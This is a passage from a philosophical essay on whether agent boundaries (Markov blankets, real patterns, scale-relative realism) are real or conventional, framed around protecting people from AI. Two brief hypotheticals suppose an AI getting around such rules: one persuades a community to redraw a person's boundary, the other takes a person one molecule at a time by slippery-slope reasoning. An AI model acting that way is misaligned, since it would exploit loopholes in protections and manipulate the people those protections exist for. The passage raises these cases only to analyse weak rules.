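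Ramstead also denies that the free energy principle is a metaphysical claim. On an instrumentalist reading, scientific models are useful fictions, and researchers may use blankets to model the boundaries of organisms without claiming that the blankets exist. This reply avoids the objection but creates a problem for anyone who wants to use blankets for AI safety. If blankets are useful fictions, their usefulness depends on the modeller's aims, and an AI with other aims might do better with a different fiction.

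In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but see a continuum where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp divide. Researchers can start with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually turn the model into a more realistic account of an actual boundary by adding more specific claims about causes, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. This is plausible for cells, though most of the evidence for realism then comes from the added biology, which Boyd's followers would have examined anyway.

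Another reply is that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to give each agent exactly one boundary, and that using auxiliary assumptions to find a boundary doesn't make it arbitrary. This seems fair, since most sciences rely on such assumptions. But a protector who uses the theory will need another way to choose among the boundaries it allows.

### Clark's many blankets

Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, thinks that an agent normally has many boundaries. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* responds to Jakob Hohwy, who holds that a blanket of sensory and motor signals marks the edge of the mind. Clark agrees that organisms have blankets, but argues that they have many, nested inside one another from the molecules in a cell up to the whole body and beyond. A spider's web lies outside the spider's body but helps keep the spider alive, so we can also draw a boundary around the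 two together. Clark argues that we can likewise include a person's notebook if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. He holds that no blanket is privileged in itself, and that we emphasise some over others to suit our explanatory purposes.

Blankets also change during an animal's life. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, and the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar. No single arrangement of blankets lasts through this change, but the animal survives. Clark concludes that we should identify a persisting agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. He thinks people do something similar when they come to depend on spectacles, pacemakers or pens.

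Clark's view is closer to Dupré's than to full conventionalism, because he treats the blankets as real and thinks we choose among them. He also says that genes control the caterpillar's sequence of stages and that its whole life cycle is an evolved strategy for survival. These facts connect the caterpillar to the butterfly regardless of our purposes. A comparable fact connecting a person to a notebook is harder to find, so our purposes probably have more influence on where we draw the boundary in that case.

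### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from reinforcement learning, argues that interests or prior commitments affect more than an agent's boundary. It starts from a standard account on which an agent is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. It argues that we can't establish any of these properties without first adopting a "reference frame", a set of commitments about what to count.

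Individuality requires a boundary, and there are usually several plausible ones. A person who holds a stick may act and feel through it, so we might count the stick as part of the agent. In a learning program built on a neural network, we can draw the boundary around the entire network or around only the last few layers, treating the earlier ones as part of the environment. The choice can change technical quantities such as the agent's optimal policy, the best way for it to act.

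Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use. A bird acts when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. An existing method for detecting agents in a causal model can find an agent with one plausible set of variables and none with another.

Goals are a problem because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. In the extreme case, every outcome has a reward of zero, so every action is optimal. We can exclude such goals only by adding a principle, for example that a goal must be simple or must help us explain the behaviour.

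Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A program that looks up its response to each input in a fixed table is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we require a change in the table.

The argument about adaptivity seems to rest on an ambiguity. Once we distinguish responding to inputs from changing how one responds, everyone can agree that the program only responds to inputs. The argument about boundaries is harder to dismiss. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but they don't formally prove their thesis and leave open how one should choose. They also mention that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make the choice less arbitrary than their main claim suggests.

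Velocity depends on a frame, but physicists have rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and in classical mechanics observers moving steadily relative to each other agree about acceleration. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency. In the example of the cell, we can convert between V and W, and both descriptions share the full set of probabilities, but leakage changes in the conversion. A theory of agent boundaries would be considerably stronger if it identified some quantity that stayed the same.

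### Agents in the eye of the predictor

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed what is probably the best-known principle for choosing a frame. We take the *intentional stance* toward something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Alternatively, we can take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that it will work as designed. For Dennett, a believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance.

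jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary and defence of Dennett on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, concludes that no observer-independent fact makes a system an agent. Dennett's own example is a race of Martians who can predict everything we do from physics. They would have no need to think of us as having beliefs, any more than we need to think of a thermostat that way.

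Dennett's position is still partly realist. He thinks the Martians would miss real patterns in our behaviour, meaning regularities that allow a shorter description and support prediction. The philosopher James McAllister, however, has argued that all patterns in data are equally real. Like Dennett, jbkjr accepts that there is an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. Being an agent would then be like being visible, which depends on the observer's eyes but isn't a matter of opinion.

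Chris Leong, a commenter, describes a case that is a problem for a purely behavioural test. A hidden magnet moves a metal ball so that the ball appears to have aims of its own. We may predict the ball well by taking the intentional stance, but if we knew about the magnet, we wouldn't call the ball an agent. We would look for whatever controls the magnet. The stance can therefore help us detect that something agent-like is going on, but we need some knowledge of causes to locate the agent.

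Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection in the comments. People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk claim that a system will behave in a new and disastrous way after it is deployed, and they usually explain this by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that we have predicted the system well by taking the intentional stance, we need a reason to expect the predictions to keep working in situations unlike any observed so far. None of those observed involved human extinction. Shah thinks the argument needs further support, such as details of the system's mechanism, evidence from trends, or an analysis of how such systems generalise.

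jbkjr replied that we could require the stance to predict behaviour in new situations too, and conceded that we would need further assumptions about a system's internal workings to know when it would. Shah agreed with this. The same problem affects boundaries that we accept because they have been useful for prediction. A system might treat people as ending at the skin because this has worked in every case it has met. That success wouldn't tell us where it would draw the line for someone with a brain implant, unless we also knew why it drew the line at the skin.

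### Persons as bundles of obligations

Some boundaries may depend on practice more directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities assign personhood to solve practical problems, rather than discovering who is a person. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, some of which can be granted without the others. A community can grant them without showing that the recipient is conscious. For example, maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, because owners are often distant or hard to identify. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle, New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori.

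Leibo and colleagues consider an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it caused harm, there might be no human to hold responsible, so a community might make the agent itself answerable. They add that the boundary of the "person" would depend on who was asking. For a user with a long relationship with a chatbot, the person might be the model together with the history of their conversations. For a court, it would be everything needed to hold the system to account, including its money and registration.

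They deny that this is relativism, because they don't claim that moral truths vary between cultures. They would rather ask which way of treating something would be most useful than what a person really is. They also quote the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called the Western conception of the person as a bounded, unified centre of awareness "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". Geertz's observation is evidence that ideas of the self vary, but much weaker evidence that people elsewhere have trouble telling where one human body stops and another starts.

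Even a status that people assign seems to need something to attach to. For Leibo and colleagues, a person must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Bodies and names make humans easy to address, while corporations need registration. A court can arrest a ship partly because the ship has a hull and stays in one piece when towed. The law determines the ship's liabilities but didn't have to determine its physical boundaries. For an AI agent running on many machines at once, the law might have to determine the agent's boundaries as well as its liabilities.

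### Does dependence on interests make a boundary arbitrary?

A boundary that depends on our interests is in many cases not arbitrary, because an interest can leave very little choice about where to draw it. A surgeon who wants to prevent infection has to treat the skin and the lining of the gut as boundaries, because facts about bacteria and tissue mostly determine which boundaries matter for that aim. If she used a line one metre from the patient's body instead, her patients would fare worse, even if her colleagues had agreed to call that line the boundary.

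Sometimes the facts don't favor one option over another. Traffic can keep to the left or the right, and a country has to pick one. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that the other side would have worked as well, but drivers can't ignore it once others rely on it. Leibo and colleagues say that norms in general can be arbitrary in this sense even though people care greatly about which ones they have. The boundary of a patient with a pacemaker might be partly arbitrary in the same way, if there were several acceptable ways to draw it and a hospital had to choose one.

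Conventional boundaries can also be easy to find. A county line corresponds to nothing in the soil, but anyone can look it up, and an AI trained on human writing would know where many such lines are. It would presumably also pick up much of the entrenchment that Goodman thought makes "green" preferable to "grue". So even if conventionalism is true, an AI could learn where we draw people's boundaries. But it couldn't do what some of the more ambitious hopes for boundaries require, which is to work them out from physics or statistics alone, without studying us or sharing our interests.

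A boundary that rests on practice is less secure in another way, because someone can move it by changing the practice. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which a committed minority above a critical size led a whole group to adopt its convention. If a person's boundary were only what a community treated as such, an AI that persuaded enough people to treat it differently could get access to what had been inside without violating the rule. It would be much harder to use persuasion to move a boundary that the immune system maintains.

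## Realism about what exists at each scale

Scale-relative realists hold that a cell and a biofilm can both have real boundaries, each at its own scale, and that people do not decide where those boundaries lie. Their central idea comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which defends the reality of beliefs.

Dennett asked when a pattern in some data is real and not merely apparent. The least efficient way to describe data is to list every item, which he calls the bit map. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Random data have no such description.

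His first example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars, with random noise added. Listing all the dots takes 900 bits. If each dot has a 25 percent chance of having been flipped, we can describe the bars in a few bits and then encode the exceptions in about 900 × H(0.25), or 730 bits. If the chance is 50 percent, H is 1 and the saving disappears. So a pattern can be real even if it has many exceptions, which helps the realist about agent boundaries because all such boundaries leak.

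### A glider in eighteen bits

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off.

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a group of five live cells that reappears after four steps with the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves are fixed in place, and after a few more steps the glider has none in common with the original.

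Suppose that a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains one glider and nothing else, and that opposite edges join so that the glider never runs off. A record of 100 steps, cell by cell, takes

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 bits.

We could instead state where the glider starts and which form it has. There are 10,000 positions and 16 forms (four directions of travel, with four shapes for each), and

log₂ (10,000 × 16) ≈ 17.3,

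so 18 bits are enough, plus the fixed cost of stating the rule.

Much of this saving comes from the rule, which determines every later step from the first, so 10,000 bits and the rule would be enough to specify any history. The glider accounts only for the reduction from 10,000 bits to 18, but it also makes prediction easier. Someone who had the 18 bits and knew only the rule for cells would have to update 10,000 cells 100 times to find out where the glider ends up. If they also knew that a glider moves one cell diagonally every 4 steps, they could divide 100 by 4 and conclude that it ends up 25 cells along the diagonal.

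The same grid can contain patterns on a much larger scale. In principle, we could use about ten trillion cells to build a computer out of gliders and similar objects, and program it to play chess. We could then predict the grid's behavior either by calculating the state of trillions of cells or by taking the intentional stance and asking what a good player would do. The second method is far easier but riskier, because stray debris may wreck the computer before it makes its move.

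Debris can destroy a lone glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats the glider as a simple model of a living system and divides everything that could disturb it into what destroys it and what does not. We may choose to study gliders, but the game's rule determines which disturbances a glider survives. A realist would like to be able to say that what living cells and people can survive is likewise independent of what we choose to study.

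Dennett does not go this far. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both may get rich, in which case both patterns are real. Dennett thinks two interpretations of one person's beliefs could likewise be equally good over the long run and still give opposite predictions about a major decision. There might be no deeper fact about which was right, and the choice between them would be up to the observer.

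### What Ladyman and Ross require of a real pattern

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea from beliefs to everything that exists. They call their view rainforest realism, in contrast to Quine's preference for an ontology as sparse as a desert. The book's definition, which Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, begins "To be is to be a real pattern" and then sets several conditions.

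A real pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, so the predictor must be something that could exist in our universe. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the definition mentions perspectives because anyone who uses a theory needs some way of getting information about the system and some internal states to compute with, and can't include a complete description of themselves in the model. A pattern may therefore be real even if no human has noticed it, but not if only a being outside the universe could follow it.

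The pattern must also encode information about some structure more efficiently than a bit map of that structure does. And from at least one of the perspectives that make the pattern projectible, some aspect of the structure must be impossible to track without the pattern.

Later in the book, Ladyman and Ross restate these last conditions in terms of logical depth, a notion from the theory of computation. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer would need to produce something from its shortest description, rather than the length of that description. The difference matters for the glider, because the same 18 bits lead to the answer after either a million updates or one division. The comparison must concern prediction, though, because copying out a stored bit map takes very little computation.

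The restated definition also excludes a pattern if a physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower logical depth. Suppose we call two unrelated gliders in opposite corners of a grid a "biglider". We can predict everything about the biglider by following each glider separately, so we don't need to add bigliders to the list of what exists. The cells don't make the glider redundant, because predicting its path from them takes more computation.

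The edge of a biofilm would have to pass the same test. If biologists could predict everything the film does by considering its cells one at a time, with no more computation than treating it as a unit requires, the film would not be a further real pattern. But if nutrients and signals circulate through the whole film, treating it as a unit may take much less computation. Whether it does is a better question than whether the film is "really" an individual, because biologists could make progress on it by comparing models.

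### Choosing the scale without choosing the facts

Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists is relative to scale in space and time. In a later chapter in a 2026 MIT Press volume on real patterns, Ladyman adds that scales also differ in how many parts a system has and how often they interact. For example, a few particles in a vast volume do not behave like a gas. Yet the gases that astronomers study contain fewer atoms and molecules per unit of volume than the best vacuum ever made in a laboratory. Whether a region contains a gas therefore depends on its size.

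We choose the purpose of a description, which can make this view sound like conventionalism, but Ladyman replies that the world limits which descriptions work. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a body a "material particle" if it is so small that the distances between its parts don't matter for the purposes of the investigation, so even a planet can be a particle for some purposes. Treating a planet as a point predicts its orbit well, whatever anyone has agreed to call it. Classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons, and no purpose or agreement would change that.

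The two views differ in what they imply about mistakes. Suppose a community decides that at the scale of hours and micrometres, a cell's boundary lies halfway between its membrane and its nucleus. A full conventionalist might accept that as the boundary for that community. On Ladyman and Ross's view, the community is wrong about that scale, because the chemistry doesn't change there as it does at the membrane. The community could move to the scale of atoms, where the membrane breaks up into molecules, but this wouldn't make it right about the scale of cells.

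Ladyman accepts that many real things have vague edges. Geologists agree about the major tectonic plates, even though the total number depends on how they define a plate and no plate has an edge precise to the millimetre. An agent's boundary could likewise be real without having a precise location, though a rule against crossing it would still need a margin around it.

The relations between scales are also matters of fact. Ray optics treats light as travelling in straight lines, which works when the wavelength is small compared with the objects the light meets. When it fails, wave optics explains why. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rules for when one of their frames works or why it fails.

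A similar rule covers part of the relation between a cell and a biofilm. A molecule takes roughly L²/(2D) to diffuse a distance L, where D is about 1,000 square micrometres per second for a small molecule in water. It crosses a cell one micrometre wide in about half a millisecond, but takes about five seconds to cross a film 100 micrometres thick, and longer if the matrix slows it down. A film that depends on diffusing signals for coordination therefore can't act as a unit over a few milliseconds, though it might over several hours. We choose which period to study, but how far the molecules travel in that period is a physical fact.

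### Cells, bees and hives

On this view, a cell, an organism and a colony can each have a boundary at its own scale. The honeybee, which Mann used to distinguish organisms from agents, shows how the claims are compatible.

| Thing | Rough scale | Boundary | A prediction that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the bee's cells | Micrometres, seconds to days | The cell membrane | If the membrane tears badly, the concentrations inside even out and the cell dies. |
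| A worker bee | Centimetres, weeks | The surface of her body | If she gets no food, she starves, even if the hive is full of honey. |
| The colony | Metres, years | The nest, together with the foragers that return to it | It can outlive every worker now in it, but not the permanent loss of a queen. |

All three predictions are true, and no single boundary is the bee's only "real" one. The colony persists much as a glider does, because its organisation continues while new workers replace old ones.

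Some of these claims would conflict without the reference to scale. Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss a similar objection from the philosopher Juha Saatsi. Gravity is a force in Newton's theory, which works well within its range, but not in general relativity. Someone who believed in whatever a successful theory describes would apparently have to accept both that gravity is a force and that it isn't. Ladyman and Lorenzetti respond that the entities of such theories are real patterns at particular scales. We can likewise say that the agent ends at the bee's surface at one scale and at the edge of the hive at another.

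Realism about what exists at each scale works less well when both candidates for the agent are involved at the same scale. When a worker bee stings an intruder, the event takes about a second and happens within a few centimetres. We can explain it by what happens in her nerves and muscles, or by what it does for the hive. We can't tell from the event's size or duration whether the bee or the hive is the agent.

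This would probably not surprise Ladyman, who denies that nature has a single hierarchy of levels and notes that living things couple processes at very different scales. He also speaks of domains, so one could treat physiology and the study of social insects as different domains. But then the choice between the bee and the hive looks more like Dupré's choice between classifications that cut across each other. The facts about each pattern remain independent of us, but scale no longer separates the patterns.

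### The economic agent

Economics provides another case in which the agent and the organism may not be the same thing. Ross, a philosopher and economist, argues in *The Economic Agent: Not Human, But Important* that the agent of economic theory is not the whole human being.

Economists usually take an agent to be something that makes consistent choices in response to incentives. A person who resolves on Monday to save money and then spends it all on Friday fits this description poorly. An economist might predict such a person better by treating the Monday saver and the Friday spender as two agents with opposing preferences. For other purposes, the economist might do better to treat a whole household or firm as a single agent. The economic agent would be smaller than the person in the first case and larger in the second, even though the physical boundary of the person's body would not change.

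This separation affects how we interpret evidence about people. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a debate about *Every Thing Must Go* in the journal *Metascience*, one critic, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, cited experiments in which people from many societies played games about dividing money. In every society studied, models based on self-interest failed to predict how people played. Ladyman and Ross, who wrote *Every Thing Must Go*, replied that economic theory had never depended on self-interest, so the results did not require revising the theory.

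The reply is easier to accept if an economic agent need not be a person. But if economists could redraw the agent whenever a prediction failed, no observation would count against their claim to have found an agent. A real pattern has to be projectible, so the redrawn agent must also help predict choices that economists have not yet seen. The same requirement should apply to someone who moves the boundary of an AI system or a colony to save a theory of agency.

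### Where the Game of Life misleads

Ladyman now thinks that the Game of Life is misleading. Its cells form a privileged lowest level that determines everything else exactly, but we don't know that nature has such a level, and our best physics does not describe one. The cells also don't really affect one another, because the real mechanism is the computer that runs the game, whatever it is made of. A glider persists only in its structure, whereas organisms have to exploit physical and chemical mechanisms to survive. The organisational account of agency requires something close to this.

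Real patterns in science usually lose information too. The ideal gas laws describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, although it has about 10²³ degrees of freedom, and nobody can recover the motions of the particles from those three quantities. The 18 bits for the glider, by contrast, let us recover every cell exactly. A boundary that summarises a person will be more like the gas laws. It may be reliable for most predictions but omit details that matter in an unusual case.

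The difference most relevant to boundaries is in the evidence. We can identify a glider only from the states of the cells, whereas a real object normally shows up in several independent ways. Ladyman calls the demand for such independent evidence triangulation. Scientists universally accepted atoms only when evidence from many parts of chemistry and physics agreed. Jean Perrin's determinations of the number of atoms persuaded the physicist Henri Poincaré because quite different methods gave matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but came to accept them because of magnetic patterns on the ocean floor.

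Cell membranes pass this test easily. A microscope shows them, electrodes measure a voltage across them, and chemists can isolate the fats and proteins they contain. A person's skin does at least as well. The boundary in Friston's simulated soup does worse, since it rests on a single kind of influence between particles. A boundary that an algorithm finds by minimising leakage in one set of data would be in the same position until another kind of measurement confirmed it.

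It is harder to say what evidence would triangulate the boundary around a person's plans or beliefs. Speech, behaviour and brain scans are different kinds of evidence, but researchers often interpret the scans by asking people what they are thinking, so the methods aren't fully independent. Triangulation also shows only that something exists, not that it is the boundary of an agent.

### Wallace on what patterns leave out

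The philosopher of physics David Wallace argues in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024) that real patterns only partly explain how things at different scales are related. His example is a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. Describing it fully at the level of atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, for the positions and velocities of some 10²⁴ atoms. Describing it as a fluid takes a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature, and the Navier–Stokes equation governs how they change. Fluids don't appear in the theory of atoms, so we can ask whether the box contains one.

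Wallace thinks a fluid is a real pattern in the behaviour of atoms, because theories that include it explain and predict so much. Physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from that behaviour. But he asks what we add by calling the pattern real, since a scientist who uses the concept of a fluid does the same work whether she calls fluids real or a fiction. Ladyman and Ross define real patterns by how far they compress information, and someone else might define them by their power to explain. Wallace doesn't see how to settle such a disagreement. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, rejects the distinction between real patterns and others.

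Wallace treats the mathematics as the primary description of the world. It is a mathematical fact that certain large-scale quantities obey an equation of their own, which we can use without following each atom. But how we divide the system into objects and properties is partly a matter of convenience. We can take density as basic and calculate mass from it, or take mass as basic and define density from it. The equations are the same either way, and physicists see no need to ask which description is true.

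For a cell, the factual question is whether a few quantities inside it, together with what reaches it from outside, are enough to predict how those quantities will change. This resembles Critch's question of whether a decision rule describes the system well. Calling the system an "agent" and its edge a "boundary" would be a further step, and partly our choice. However, biologists have nothing like the derivation of the Navier–Stokes equation for getting from molecules to agents. Wallace himself hesitates to apply his view outside physics, where theories depend much more on ordinary language.

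He nevertheless suggests that some well-formed questions may have no answer even when we understand the science perfectly well. One of his tentative examples is whether a fetus is a human being. If he is right, miyazono's question about when a fetus acquires its own boundary may be another. Designers who needed an answer would then have to choose one, because a better theory of patterns wouldn't provide it.

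Wallace also observes that physicists normally talk about either atoms or fluids, depending on the scale, and not both at once. He allows exceptions, as when a subatomic particle leaves a trail in the vapour of a cloud chamber. Rules for protecting people would constantly need such exceptions. A rule against infecting people, for example, has to mention both the person and the virus, which is about a ten-millionth of a metre across. The rule therefore needs an account of how events at the smaller scale affect the larger one, as well as a true boundary claim at each scale.

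### Objections to rainforest realism

Stanford and colleagues raise several objections that bear on boundaries. The metaphysician Katherine Hawley couldn't tell whether Ladyman and Ross take individual things to be real patterns or only devices for keeping track of such patterns, since they seem to say both. If an agent is only such a device, it is unclear in what sense its boundary is real. Ladyman and Ross granted that their account of structure was incomplete.

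Hawley also thought Ladyman and Ross dismissed vagueness too quickly. They regard the question of exactly where a mountain stops as a pseudo-problem. Hawley agreed that nobody can find the exact edge, but pointed out that we still need to know how to reason with vague terms and what goes wrong in slippery-slope arguments. This is a practical problem for a protected boundary. If an AI were allowed to take one more molecule from a person because one molecule never makes a difference, it could repeat the argument until nothing of the person was left.

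Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, questioned whether predictive success shows that a theory has found real structure. In the early nineteenth century, J. F. Meckel believed that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors, and from this he correctly predicted that gill slits would appear at some stage of human development. Biologists later rejected this relation between development and ancestry, and did not keep it even as an approximation.

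Ladyman and Ross replied that such a specific claim about history was never a plausible description of structure. In biology, they look for structure in mathematical generalisations about what kinds of information biological processes can transmit. The reply protects their theory but creates a problem for claims about agent boundaries, because "Cells repair their membranes" is also a generalisation about what evolution happened to produce. It could be a real pattern by their definition, but it would not have the security they claim for structure. A theory of boundaries could therefore make some striking predictions and still be wrong.

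The social theorist Dave Elder-Vass objected in 2025 that Ladyman and Ross apply conclusions drawn from quantum mechanics to everything else. The objection has some force against their rejection of individual things, since their main evidence is that quantum particles don't behave statistically as distinct individuals would. Humphreys offered them some support by pointing out that even ordinary gases of identical particles don't show the increase in entropy on mixing that we would expect if the particles were distinguishable. But this is still evidence about particles, and it gives little support to the same conclusion about bees or people.

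The objection matters because Ladyman and Ross also attack what they call the containment metaphor, which pictures the world as big things with little things inside them. An agent boundary has an inside and an outside, so someone who accepted their attack in full might have to abandon the idea of such boundaries, or at least explain it differently. Their case for scale-relativity doesn't require this, because Ladyman supports it with levers, gases and tectonic plates, none of which depends on the strange behaviour of quantum particles. One can therefore accept that different things exist at different scales and still hold that, at the scale of cells, a membrane has an inside.

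## Whether any test rules out gerrymandered boundaries

Every realist needs a way to tell a genuine division from a gerrymandered one. Lewis, for example, uses the length of definitions, and Ladyman and Ross use prediction. McAllister argues that no test of this kind can work for patterns in data. If he is right, we could never show from data that a person's skin is a more real boundary than a line around one person's hand and another person's hat.

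### McAllister's argument

The argument starts from the fact that every dataset is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. For example, we can write the instrument readings 3, 5, 4 and 6 as the pattern 10, 20, 30, 40 plus the remainder −7, −15, −26, −34, and we could do the same with any other four numbers. McAllister calls the remainder noise, though it need not involve any error.

Scientists use this freedom. Oceanographers find one pattern in measurements of sea level that puts the equator about 20 kilometres higher than the poles, and they attribute it to the Earth's rotation. In another pattern, which they attribute to uneven gravity, the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. They also find that the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end, because of factors such as tides, currents and wind. Each pattern leaves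 a different remainder, and oceanographers take each pattern as evidence of different causes.

Someone who thinks that only some patterns correspond to structures in the world must be able to say how those patterns differ from the rest. McAllister argues that the answer can't presuppose which structures the world contains, since that is what we are trying to find out. He also rules out answers that depend on our preferences, such as a rule that only patterns with less than 10 percent noise are real. He thinks Ladyman and Ross violate both restrictions, because they rely on current physics to say which predictors are possible and favour the most economical pattern without showing that it is the one that corresponds to a structure in the world.

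McAllister then considers projectibility. Every pattern occurs in every dataset with some amount of noise, so a pattern found in old data can't be absent from new data. Calling it projectible can only mean that it has no more noise in the new data than in the old. But he regards any such threshold as arbitrary. If the noise rises, we should revise our estimate of the noise, but we have no reason to call the pattern unreal.

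In his view, a compression test also fails to rule out gerrymandered boundaries. Suppose a structure causes pattern P, which compresses our data best, and nothing causes pattern Q. We could repeat the experiment with different background causes, chosen so that Q compresses the new data better than P. The test would then select Q, even though the structure still causes P.

McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all are. One of his arguments is that the world causes the whole of a dataset, so something in the world must cause each component, including what we call noise. For example, astronomers studying the spectra of stars used to ignore the lines that ozone in the atmosphere adds. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

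### The weakest step

The positive argument seems to be the weakest part. Something caused the first reading to be 3, but its component of 10 needn't have had a cause, because we picked the 10 and got the −7 by subtraction. A reading of 8 would still have had a component of 10, with a remainder of −2. Every dataset contains every pattern in this sense, so we would find the pattern whatever the world was like, and finding it can't be evidence of anything. The ozone lines are different because they would have been fainter if there had been less ozone.

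The size of the remainder can be evidence, and this also weakens the argument about projectibility. In Dennett's picture of black and white bars, each of the 900 dots had a 25 percent chance of being flipped. Suppose we try to predict a second picture of the same bars, with fresh noise, from three patterns: the bars, an exact copy of the first picture, and a random arrangement of dots. If a pattern gets a proportion e of the dots wrong, using it saves 900 × (1 − H(e)) bits in recording the second picture.

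| Pattern | Dots wrong in the first picture | Dots wrong in the second picture | Bits saved on the second picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bars | 25% | 25% | 170 |
| A copy of the first picture | 0% | 37.5% | 41 |
| Random dots | 50% | 50% | 0 |

(These are expected values. The copy is wrong wherever exactly one of the two pictures has a flipped dot, which has a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75.)

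By McAllister's definition the random dots are projectible, since their noise doesn't rise. But Dennett required a pattern to support predictions better than chance, and the random dots fail that test. The 50 percent threshold is not arbitrary, because at that point the pattern gives no information about the picture. The calculation still depends on describing the picture dot by dot, so it doesn't remove the problem of choosing variables.

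The argument about compression has a related weakness. If we arrange the background causes so that Q fits the data well, then our arrangement causes Q. For example, someone who adjusts the noise until horizontal stripes appear has put stripes in the picture. But McAllister is right that enough noise can hide a real structure, so we shouldn't expect every real pattern to compress every dataset that its cause affects.

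### Patterns that turn up again

In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading replies to earlier versions of McAllister's argument. She accepts that every pattern is compatible with the data but points out that few are robust. A robust pattern recurs when we repeat the same procedure, and we can also reach it by different procedures, which Ladyman calls triangulation.

Brading compares the situation to Newton's first law, on which a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. We can choose any body as our standard of uniform motion and then invent forces to account for how everything else moves. The law still has content, because it is a substantial fact about the world that some choices let us trace all the forces to interactions between bodies, and that these interactions follow simple laws. It is likewise a substantial fact that some patterns recur, even though we can find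 any pattern once.

McAllister would object that we rely on background knowledge to decide which procedures should agree. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2009), he discusses measurements of lead's melting point. If we assume that an element's melting point depends only on its atomic number, we will treat a horizontal line through the data as significant and the scatter around it as noise. But the evidence for that assumption is a pattern in earlier data, and we would have to justify treating that pattern as significant too. Brading grants that there is some circularity here, but thinks McAllister needs to show that it is worse than in Newton's case and that his challenge isn't just general scepticism.

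McAllister also rejects consilience, the idea that patterns in different datasets are real if they are evidence of the same structure. His 2026 chapter refers to earlier work for the details, including *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data*, which concludes that the world must have all possible structures. Consilience requires that one structure can cause several patterns, and the 2009 paper gives three objections to this:

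- No observation could count for or against attributing several patterns to one structure.
- A structure that causes several patterns must have several facets, and we could equally call each facet a structure.
- If we prefer fewer structures for the sake of simplicity, we should say that a single structure causes everything.

The first objection looks wrong. Suppose three independent methods of counting atoms could each have given any of 100 results with equal probability. If unrelated structures lay behind them, all three would agree only one time in 10,000, so their agreement would be strong evidence of a common cause. As for the second objection, facets that always change together differ from structures that change separately, whatever we call them. This difference also answers the third objection, since a single structure behind everything would not explain why some patterns agree and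 others don't. McAllister himself is less firm in 2026. He doubts that a few structures cause many patterns, but he leaves the possibility open.

Brading concedes that different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests, so robustness doesn't show that the world has only one structure. A cell's membrane and the outer edge of a biofilm could both be robust.

### Viruses and trout-turkeys

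A robust pattern might still be only a summary of what its parts do. Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, propose a test for when a scientific realist should count a higher-level thing as existing in its own right. The thing must take part in dependencies that are novel and that screen off lower-level details.

Let B be a higher-level fact, A something that depends on it, and L the lower-level details underlying B. Screening off requires that the details matter when we don't know B, but make almost no difference once we do:

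P(A | L) > P(A), and P(A | B, L) ≈ P(A | B).

The second condition resembles the condition for a Markov blanket, with B standing between L and A. The second condition is only approximate, because higher-level regularities usually have exceptions.

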